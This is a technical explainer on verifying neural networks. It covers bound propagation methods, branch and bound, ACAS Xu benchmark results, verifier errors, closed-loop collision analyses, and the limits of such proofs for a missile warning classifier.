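Plain intervals put the hidden units between 11 and 27 and between 5 and 11, which gives an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22 on their difference. Symbolic intervals keep the formulas for the hidden units and subtract them, which gives d + 2a. Both sums are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the range from 6 to 16 is exact. Halving the range of a and applying plain intervals to each half also lowers the upper bound, to 16 when a is between 1 and 3 and to 20 when a is between 3 and 5.

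Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals removed about 86% of the error of plain ones. No single linear formula describes the output of an unstable ReLU, whose input can be positive or negative, so ReluVal drops the formula there and keeps only the output's limits, 0 and u. Both ReLUs in y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) are unstable when x runs from −1 to 1, so symbolic intervals still give an upper limit of 2. Splitting the range at 0 lowers the limit to 1, because it separates the same two cases as splitting the first ReLU.

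Bounding each output separately also loses the dependencies between outputs. Most ACAS Xu properties compare the scores of different advisories. If two scores both have bounds of 0 and 10, those bounds can't show which score is lower, even if one is always lower by 1. Verifiers therefore bound the difference between the scores, treating it as one more weighted sum at the end of the network.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

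A better way to handle an unstable ReLU is to enclose it between straight lines. If its input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output f satisfies

f ≤ u(b − l) / (u − l).

This upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from an output of 0 at b = l to an output of u at b = u. The lower bounds are f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b. Together, the three inequalities describe a triangle that contains every point on the graph and some points the ReLU can't produce.

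A solver-based verifier already used the triangle, but it computed l and u with plain intervals, which made the triangles large. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) combined the lines with symbolic formulas in a second verifier, Neurify. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at b = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, the gap is 0.75, whereas ReluVal's constant limit of 3 can be too high by 3. The gap shrinks towards zero as either l or u approaches zero, so a ReLU that is almost stable adds little error.

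The lines also preserve part of the dependence on the inputs. For the two-ReLU network on the range from −1 to 1, the upper lines give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, and the limit is exact without any split. This rarely happens in larger networks, but Wang and colleagues report that Neurify's lines removed, on average, about 60% more of the error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. The benefit builds up through the network because an error in an early layer can grow in later layers.

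CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) use similar lines. CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer. To find an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with a lower line. This leaves a weighted sum of the values in the layer before. Repeating the step for each earlier layer leaves a linear formula in the network's inputs alone. To find the formula's maximum, CROWN sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the higher value. The lines for a hidden unit depend on its own l and u, so CROWN first has to compute these in the same way, layer by layer.

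The backward step needs a single lower line for each ReLU. Any line f ≥ αb is valid if the slope α is between 0 and 1, and CROWN usually sets α to 1 if u is greater than −l and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines for each ReLU on its own, but it can be a poor choice for the network as a whole.

The two-ReLU network with x between −1 and 2 shows why. The input of ReLU(x) runs from −1 to 2, so the rule gives a slope of 1. The input of ReLU(−x) runs from −2 to 1, so the rule gives a slope of 0. The resulting lower limit is y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. If both ReLUs have the same slope α, the lower limit is αx − αx = 0, which is the true minimum.

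α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each slope in the direction that tightens the limit. Neural networks are trained in much the same way, so the calculation runs well on graphics processors. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, which means the optimisation can stop early without making a proof unsound.

### Branch and bound

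Even with optimised slopes, the bounds are often too loose to prove a property that covers a large set of inputs. In the 2026 verification competition, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple used the bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu queries in which the property holds.

The run times are listed by query number, without property names, but the verdicts closely fit the order of Katz and colleagues' list. If the numbering follows that order, all 54 proofs concern the third and fourth properties, which cover narrow sets of close encounters. SuperSimple proved none of the 45 queries for the first property, which covers distant intruders in every direction.

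Branch and bound deals with such cases by dividing them:

1. Compute limits for the whole set of inputs. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs. If one breaks the property, stop.
3. If neither step gives an answer, split the problem into two smaller ones and repeat the procedure on each.

The property holds if the verifier proves it on every part, and a single counterexample refutes it. The proof can differ from part to part. For example, to prove that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" in a set of encounters, a verifier can show that strong left always scores better than "clear of conflict" in one part and that strong right always does in another.

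Neurify splits on ReLUs, as Reluplex does, starting with those that most influence the output. A split ReLU no longer needs a triangle. A linear solver then checks whether the remaining constraints allow a violation. If they do, the violation may still be a false alarm, because the triangles around the other ReLUs contain points those ReLUs cannot produce. Neurify therefore runs the solver's input through the actual network. If the output satisfies the property, Neurify splits another ReLU.

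Calling a linear solver for every branch is slow. Bound propagation is faster, but its basic form uses only the input ranges and cannot take into account the condition that a split adds. β-CROWN, published in 2021, was designed to include that condition.

The two-ReLU network on the range from −1 to 1 again provides a small example. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, its output is x, and x ≥ 0. The second ReLU's output is at least 0, so y ≥ x. Over the full range of x, this gives only y ≥ −1, because the calculation ignores the condition x ≥ 0. β-CROWN includes the condition by subtracting it with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

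y ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

Because x is never negative in this branch, subtracting βx cannot raise the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds. With β = 1, the limit rises from −1 to 0, which is the exact minimum. β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent, and every permitted value of either gives a valid limit.

In this example, a verifier could shorten the range of x. In a larger network, the input of a ReLU usually depends on all the network's inputs, so the condition b ≥ 0 cuts diagonally through the set of inputs, and a range for each input can't describe what remains. The multiplier still allows bound propagation to use the condition. A graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

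The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It can also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of ReLU states. For smaller networks, it can use integer programming with bounds from α-CROWN.

Another family of methods computes the exact set of possible outputs. It represents values as star sets, each obtained by applying a linear formula to all points that satisfy certain linear constraints. When a star set reaches an unstable ReLU, the verifier splits it in two, and the pieces that reach the output together form the exact result. This analysis can give engineers the complete set of inputs that break a property, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. nnenum therefore uses approximate sets where they suffice, and NNV tries approximate sets first and uses exact ones only if those fail. The two approaches are closely related, and *Algorithms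 for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats ReluVal's symbolic limits as star sets too.

### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

Verifiers can split the input ranges, as ReluVal does, or the ReLUs, as Neurify does. Halving an input range produces two smaller boxes, so the verifier can rerun the same bound calculation on each without extra conditions. It also narrows the range of every unit that depends on that input. Many unstable ReLUs then become stable, and the triangles around the others shrink. Splitting a ReLU makes that one ReLU exact but may barely tighten the bounds on the rest.

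However, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2^4096 for an infrared image of 64 by 64 pixels. A verifier can choose which ranges to halve, but narrowing the ranges of a few pixels barely changes the limits on the output when thousands of pixels each contribute a little to it. Wang and colleagues, who had split inputs in ReluVal, gave this as a reason for splitting ReLUs in Neurify.

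Input splitting therefore suits ACAS Xu, because each network has only five input ranges to divide, compared with 300 ReLUs. ReluVal halves the range of the input that influences the output most. It avoids splitting an input if the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, because checking the two ends of the range is then enough.

Developers of later tools made similar choices. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, much as Marabou does with its limit of ten inputs. α,β-CROWN supports both kinds of split, and its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that they found a way to discard parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample during either kind of split.

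Because the networks have so few inputs, even crude bounds can prove many queries. Agate, an unfinished tool in the 2026 competition, combined plain interval bounds with input splitting on a graphics processor. It proved 85 of the 139 ACAS Xu queries in which the property holds, although a bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Wang and colleagues proved that repeatedly halving the input ranges brings the computed limits as close to the true output range as desired in a finite number of steps. That is enough to prove a property that holds with some margin. But if the true maximum exactly equals the permitted maximum, the computed limit may approach it forever without reaching it. ReLU splitting doesn't have this problem in exact arithmetic, because a network has a finite number of ReLUs and each has only two cases.

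### From days to seconds on ACAS Xu

The first large gains in speed came within about a year of Reluplex. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 15 properties, including Katz and colleagues' ten, and found it 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. On an eight-core machine without a graphics processor, ReluVal took less than four hours to settle a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days. Later in 2018, the same group reported that Neurify was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex and 20 times faster than ReluVal. Neurify combined tighter limits with a different way of splitting, so the averages don't show how much each change contributed.

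The competition gives a more recent and more independent measure, because the organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu set applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 queries in total. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all of them in 2026, each within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found a counterexample in the other 47.

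If the queries follow the order of the properties, these results resolve the cases that Reluplex left open. The first property holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time. The second fails on 39 networks. The seventh, which Reluplex could not settle, is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, although NeuralSAT and nnenum did not find one within the time limit.

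The six properties that apply to a single network allow the most direct comparison. All times are in seconds.

| Property | Verdict in 2026 | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | proven | 19,355 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 | proven | 180,288 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| 7 | violated | timeout | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | violated | 40,102 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 9 | proven | 99,634 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
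| 10 | proven | 19,944 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The newer tools were about 3,000 to 47,000 times faster than Reluplex on the five properties that Reluplex settled. PyRAT took roughly five minutes in total for the whole set, while Reluplex took about ten days for the smaller set it completed. The slowest cases were two proofs of the second property. Each of the three tools took between 13 and 18 seconds on one, and PyRAT took 25 seconds on the other.

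Part of this gain comes from hardware. The three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor and 32 virtual processors, whereas Reluplex used no graphics processor. But nnenum also ran without a graphics processor, on 64 virtual processors, and still proved all 139 queries in which the property holds. It took 36 seconds on the sixth property, which was about 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. Even if the 64 processors made it 64 times faster, a speedup of more than 75 times would remain. Faster individual processors could explain some of that, but probably not most of it, so better methods must account for a large share of the gain.

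The methods have also become much easier to reproduce. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and that it came second overall in the competition. It combines known techniques, such as optimised slopes and star sets, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new.

Several verifiers can now give every verdict for the 2017 benchmark's 45 networks and ten properties in seconds. But both the networks and the properties have been public for years, so developers have had time to tune their tools to them. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions. A fast result on this benchmark is weaker evidence of how fast a verifier will be on a new network than a fast result on a network its developers had never seen.

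Small changes to how a network is built can make it harder to verify, even when its outputs stay the same. The Relusplitter set in the 2026 competition rewrites networks from ACAS Xu and several image benchmarks so that they have more unstable ReLUs but compute the same outputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 of its queries, but PyRAT settled only 94.

The competition also had two new sets that, judging by their names, derive from ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe them, but both require a new file format that can express properties involving several networks, or several runs of one network. In the "monotonic" set, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each found counterexamples for all 50 queries. In the "isomorphic" set, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, but PyRAT settled 40 and Vibecheck 38, even though both had settled every query in the original set.

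## What the ACAS Xu proofs did not cover

A proof about an ACAS Xu network applies to a mathematical function that computes with exact numbers and gives a single advisory. The program on an aircraft would round its results, so it could violate a property that holds for the exact function. It would also give a new advisory every second until the encounter ended, and the aircraft could collide even if every advisory satisfied its property.

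### Rounding and software errors

The 32-bit number format used in the ACAS Xu networks keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different software may add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

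Rounding can introduce errors into a verifier's proof, so Katz and colleagues did not claim a strict guarantee for Reluplex. Jia and Rinard, and separately Zombori and colleagues, later showed that these errors can invalidate a proof. Even an error-free proof about the network in exact arithmetic does not strictly apply to the network that runs on the aircraft, which rounds its calculations.

Engineers can guard against small errors by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. If rounding can shift each score by at most 0.001, they can prove that "clear of conflict" always scores more than 0.002 worse than the best advisory. This works only if the property holds by that margin, and it does not protect against bugs in the verifier.

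Ladner and colleagues counted the answers in the regular track of the 2026 verification competition that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Their count gives some idea of how often verifiers are wrong.

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
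| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's error total reflects the bug in its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on a single set of queries about language classifiers. This pattern looks more like a bug in each tool than scattered rounding errors, although Ladner and colleagues do not give the causes.

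The count combines errors with very different consequences. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but running it through the network exposes the mistake. A false proof is much harder to detect and can put an unsafe network into service. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query, so they penalise a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, a false proof earns the same ten points as a true one.

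ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries in a set about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. It is hard to tell from these results whether ACT has a better method for these networks or is unsound, meaning that it can report proofs of false claims. The set's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

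SoundnessBench, another set in the competition, addresses this problem with queries whose answers the designers know. They built some of the queries around hidden counterexamples that standard search methods rarely find. If a tool claims a proof for one of those queries, the organisers can show that the claim is wrong even if every other tool missed the counterexample.

The results suggest that such tests are worthwhile. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the set, answered 59 of the 60 queries correctly. It got the remaining one wrong, its only recorded error in a regular track where it also answered more than 3,100 other queries. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly and made no errors, while NeuralSAT made eight errors. Because the problems are artificial, the results show that a verifier can fail, but not how often it would fail on a network that engineers intend to use.

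### Checking the answers

The competition's organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier editions, they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits slightly, to allow for rounding, but this could make a true property appear false. For example, the two-ReLU network from earlier computes |x|, which is never above 1 for x between −1 and 1. If the organisers allow an input of 1.00005, the output of 1.00005 counts as a counterexample. If one tool then proved the property and another submitted this counterexample, the organisers would have to accept both answers.

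Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated set. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the standard program rounds too. Close to the boundary of a property, the verdict still depends on which program's arithmetic is treated as correct.

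Errors can also arise before verification begins. The competition's original format for writing properties had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version with a formal grammar came out in 2026. If a verifier parsed a warning classifier's specification incorrectly, it could produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

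Some tools test their own results. ACT, for example, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the outputs fall within the bounds it computed. An output outside the bounds reveals an error, but finding no such output is only weak evidence that the bounds are correct.

A better safeguard is a certificate like Marabou's, which a separate program can check. A counterexample needs no certificate because anyone can run the network on it, but a bare claim that a property holds gives an outsider nothing to check. Certificates can be very long, and those for ACAS Xu cover an average of about 13,000 branches each.

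The competition does not yet require certificates, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal. Confidence in its ACAS Xu proofs therefore depends largely on agreement between several tools. This is good evidence, but it is weaker when the tools share methods and could share mistakes. Even a certificate would confirm only the reasoning about the exact network, not the behaviour of the rounded one.

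### Working backwards from a collision

Even a certified proof about one advisory doesn't establish that the aircraft stay apart. That requires a closed-loop analysis, which Bak and Tran found a way to do for the full range of speeds and directions.

They first changed the system slightly, so that it rounds the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft to a grid before running the network. All situations within a grid cell then receive the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The method needs no neural network verifier, so it avoids the rounding problems of verifiers, although its geometric calculations still use rounded numbers.

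Their program then works backwards from collisions, which it defines as situations where the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Starting from collisions keeps the search small, because they occupy a tiny part of the area within the system's 60,760-foot range. The first grid had a spacing of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It divided the possible collisions into:

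- 4 squares that cover the 500-foot circle,
- 11 ranges of own speed and 12 of intruder speed,
- 240 ranges of heading,
- 5 previous advisories, and
- 2 vertical cases (the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout, or one climbs or descends towards the other).

Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 partitions, which the program can check independently of one another.

For each partition, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. For example, suppose the last advisory was weak left and the aircraft flies at 200 feet per second. One second before the collision, it was about 200 feet further back and its heading was 1.5 degrees further to the right. The program runs the network for every grid cell in this earlier set and keeps only the cells where the network would have advised weak left. It then repeats the step from those cells.

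If no cells remain, the collisions in that partition cannot happen. If the search reaches a cell outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from the start of an encounter to a collision. The path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without the grid. If the replay does not end in a collision, they refine the grid and search again. They proved that this process eventually finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded system safe, but the process cannot prove the original system safe.

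Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. They also assumed that the intruder flies straight, without trying to cause a collision or avoid one. If the system fails under these conditions, noisy sensors or slow pilots are not the cause. But a proof that it is safe under them gives much less assurance about real encounters, which are less orderly.

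The model also checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. At a closing speed of 1,940 feet per second, two aircraft could cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone between checks. A proof could therefore overlook a collision, though this doesn't cast doubt on the collisions the method finds.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

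They found a tail chase more worrying. The aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system's advisories turned it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

Another collision ended a 159-second encounter with a relatively slow intruder. A few seconds earlier, the advisory had switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. Each of Katz and colleagues' ten properties covers a single advisory, so they were not designed to reveal a fault in the transition between two.

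Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, since many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. With a finer grid, their program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe at those speeds. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the result covers a small and unusual part of the system's intended use. At 964.1 feet per second, just below this range, they found another collision using the original networks.

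### Simulation against proof

The engineers had earlier simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that such a figure can't show whether the noise or the system itself caused a collision. A system can also reduce the total number of collisions while causing some new ones, as in the tail chase.

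To compare simulation with their search, Bak and Tran simulated encounters under the same ideal assumptions, with starting conditions chosen evenly across the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of the two vertical cases. A batch averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. At the lower rate, a batch has about a 93% chance of containing no collisions, even though the system is unsafe.

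The simulations might also have led an engineer to conclude, wrongly, that the aircraft was safe at higher speeds. In the simulated same-altitude collisions, the aircraft's own speed averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder's averaged 998. The paper's text reverses this pattern, but its figures are clear. The aircraft's own speed never exceeded 452 feet per second in these collisions, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882. In simulated collisions that began at different altitudes, its speed never exceeded 343, but the search found one at 964.

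Bak and Tran's collision rates are not estimates of risk, because real aircraft do not meet at evenly distributed speeds and angles. A regulator would want both simulations with realistic traffic, which can estimate how often a failure will occur, and the backward search, which can establish whether one is possible under the model's assumptions. For nuclear warning, the lack of real attacks to sample makes failure rates especially hard to estimate.

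### Proofs for simpler systems

Other researchers have proved closed-loop safety for related systems, but under narrow conditions. Julian and Kochenderfer analysed HorizontalCAS, a system modelled on ACAS Xu. According to Bak and Tran, it has fewer networks, with half as many units per layer, and the analysis fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. The analysis still took 227 processor hours, most of them spent finding which advisories the networks could give in each of 74 million small regions.

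At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. But its proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is. The HorizontalCAS analysis covers the unmodified networks and can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilots who respond slowly.

For ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, Irfan and colleagues worked forwards. They divided the possible situations into cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. From these they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until they had covered the encounter. The calculation includes every situation that can arise and some that can't, so it may fail to prove a safe system safe. With 6.86 million cells the result was inconclusive, but with 34.6 million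 they proved the aircraft would stay at least 1,000 feet apart.

That proof also fixes the speeds at 186 and 142 feet per second, and assumes that the intruder flies straight and the drone turns at exactly the modelled rate. Irfan and colleagues then allowed for errors in the turn rates of both aircraft. The guaranteed distance fell to 819 feet with errors of up to 0.1 degrees per second, and to 475 feet with errors of up to 0.2, which is below the 500 feet needed to rule out a collision. The drone might still be safe with the larger error, but they could no longer prove it with their method. Their model also uses 3.5 degrees per second for strong turns, although the advisory calls for 3. That difference of 0.5 is larger than the 0.2 error at which the proof failed.

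This study also found that the networks were not locally robust everywhere. In one network, only about 67% of the tested volume was robust. The networks still passed the closed-loop analysis, so an occasional unexpected advisory need not lead to a collision. In the same analysis, the original table guaranteed a separation of 781 feet with exact turns, which is enough to rule out a collision but less than the networks that imitate it achieved. With turn errors of up to 0.1 degrees per second, its guaranteed separation fell to 410 feet, so proving that a network matches the table would not have shown that the aircraft stay apart under those conditions.

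In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the original ACAS Xu networks without rounding the inputs. They assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude, with fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and covered every moment of the encounter, not just one per second. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting situations. The method couldn't settle the rest, most of which involved an intruder approaching from the front left or front right.

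*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, proved safety in all ten encounter scenarios it tested. It used only five of the 45 networks, those for aircraft at the same altitude, and allowed some uncertainty in the starting positions. It states that the scenarios are not meant to cover all possible encounters.

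One of the ten scenarios is a tail chase by a faster intruder. Bak and Tran, who also co-authored the ten-scenario study, later found a collision in another tail chase of this type, in which the system turned an aircraft into danger. This does not contradict the safety proof, which covers only a small set of situations around one starting point. An earlier version of the study, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, had to restrict the uncertainty in the tail-chase scenario to one of the two position coordinates because the analysis otherwise ran out of memory.

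### Closed loops that include people

For ACAS Xu, the closed-loop property is that the aircraft never collide, whatever the starting situation. A similar property for nuclear warning might be that the warning system never leads a government to order a launch when no attack has taken place. Proving this would require a model of everything between the sensors and the launch order, including the officers who assess the alert, the leaders they brief, and an adversary who may react to any change in readiness.

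An aircraft's position one second from now can be calculated from its current position, speed, heading and turn rate, but no such equation exists for how an officer judges an alert. Verification can handle some uncertainty about behaviour. Irfan and colleagues allowed any turn rate within a range, and the HorizontalCAS method allows for a pilot who responds slowly. But the pilot in these models still follows the advisory, if late or imprecisely, whereas a warning officer must first decide whether to believe the label.

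The model could list the officers' permitted responses instead of using an equation. If it permits every response, the property fails, because officers could report an attack when the classifier has detected nothing. If it assumes that officers recognise every false alarm, the property holds however bad the classifier is. A useful model would need a limit between these extremes, for example that officers never confirm an attack from satellite data alone. Written procedures might support such an assumption, but less firmly than the laws of motion support a model of aircraft, because people can break procedures.

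Such departures can also prevent a disaster. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A model of the satellites and their software could not have predicted his reasoning.

The ACAS Xu case suggests that a warning classifier may need a closed-loop guarantee even though it only provides information. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that ACAS Xu issues its advisories to remote pilots, so it doesn't necessarily steer the aircraft itself. The collisions Bak and Tran found occur when a pilot or an autopilot follows the advice.

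Still, whether a turn advisory is right depends partly on what the system advises next, whereas whether a launch label is right depends only on whether a missile has already been launched. Neither the label nor any later event can change that fact. For the classifier alone, an open-loop proof that the label is correct for every scene the sensors might deliver would therefore be enough, if engineers could produce one.

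A proof would cover a limited set of scenes, and an alert could affect whether the next scene is in that set. Operators might point other sensors at the suspected launch site or change the sensors' settings. The adversary might notice a higher state of readiness and move its forces. Either could produce inputs that the proof doesn't cover, when a correct label matters most. These possibilities are not documented features of any warning system, but the tail chase shows how a system's output can lead to a situation in which it fails.

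A property of a single network run also does not cover how late a label arrives or how long it lasts. A correct label that arrives ten minutes into the roughly thirty available may be of little use, and a false label that lasts five minutes has different consequences from one that lasts a second.

Engineers could address this with a property that covers the sensors, the tracking software and the classifier over time but stops at the officer's screen. For example, they could try to prove that a launch label appears within a minute of any launch in a stated set, or that a false launch label never lasts longer than ten seconds. Equations describe missile flight, and the label doesn't alter the missile's path, so this part of the problem is simpler than it is for ACAS Xu. But an adversary chooses the missile's design and course, so engineers could not rely on an assumption as simple as an intruder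 flying straight at constant speed.

Such a proof would support a claim about the information officers receive, but not about what they do with it. Officers would also need to know whether the proof applies to the current scene. For ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter starts from a situation not proven safe. A warning system could similarly mark each label as inside or outside the proven set. Without such a mark, officers who know the classifier is "formally verified" might place too much trust in a label that no proof covers.

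## The number of inputs

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so a single proof can cover much of its operating range. Such coverage is much harder for a warning classifier that reads images, which has thousands or millions of inputs, but proofs about small regions of the input space are still possible.

### Inputs and quantities that vary

A network's input dimension is the number of values it takes in. It is five for an ACAS Xu network and 4,096 for a network that reads a single-band image patch of 64 by 64 pixels. A property's effective dimension is the number of quantities that can vary independently within its set of inputs. It can be much lower than the input dimension because a property can hold most inputs fixed.

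For example, the 2026 verification competition had a set of queries about VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, some of these queries let a single pixel vary and others let all the inputs vary. Their overview of the benchmarks lists effective input dimensions for whole sets of queries, and these figures can be too high for a single query. One set, about handwritten digits, has a listed dimension of 792, but 784 of those values are the digit image, which is fixed in every query, so only eight can vary.

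The effective dimension also depends on how engineers write the property. Another benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, involves a camera that moves along or turns around one axis. A single number determines each image, but the benchmark gives each of the image's 5,376 values its own range. These ranges allow every image the camera could take and many it could not, such as one in which neighbouring pixels come from different camera positions. Proving the property for this larger set also proves it for the camera, but the proof is harder and may fail because of an image that could never occur.

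### Coverage and local robustness

A verifier that divides each of five input ranges into ten parts has to check 10^5 regions, which takes less than two minutes at a thousandth of a second per region. Dividing the range of each pixel in a 64 by 64 patch the same way gives 10^4096 regions. A computer that had checked a billion billion regions per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 of them.

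Having many inputs doesn't rule out proofs of local robustness, because a verifier can split ReLUs instead of inputs. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness queries, for six image classifiers with at least 3,072 inputs each. With 1,000 seconds per query, it left about 5% undecided. One classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% of the images kept their correct label when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. The designers had trained these networks to make such proofs easier.

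Without that training, the results can be much weaker. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues analysed two networks built by Boeing. One takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels, or 195,075 inputs, and labels the object shown as a person, a vehicle or unfamiliar. They tested its local robustness around each of 20 correctly labelled images, allowing two hours per query.

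| Largest change to any input | Proven | Counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The proofs therefore cover changes too small for such an image to record. They also apply only to images the network labels correctly, and its overall error rate was about 30%.

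Boeing's other network predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of each. The same verifier settled every query about this network in less than a second. The number of inputs can't explain the whole difference, because the image network is also much larger, with about 100,000 units compared with 256 in the collision network's hidden layers.

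Even many proofs of local robustness would not cover the operating range. Suppose each input has a range of length 1 and each proof covers changes of up to 0.1 in either direction. Covering the entire space would take 3,125 proofs for a network with five inputs and about 10^2863 for one with 4,096.

Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static that no sensor would ever deliver, so the count overstates the problem. A proof needs to cover only realistic images, but specifying a range of values for each pixel isn't enough to separate them from the rest. In ACAS Xu, "at least 12,000 feet away" describes a large set of encounters, and one advisory is right for most of them. A set of images in which every pixel can take any value contains all launches and all empty scenes, so no single label can be right for the whole set.

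The same problem can arise in a small set. Suppose, for example, that a faint missile plume brightens nine pixels by 20 units each. A local robustness property that allows each pixel of an empty scene to change by up to 20 units would also cover that scene with the plume in it, so a classifier that satisfied the property would miss the launch. The faintest launch that the classifier has to detect therefore limits how large a change any such property can allow around an empty scene.

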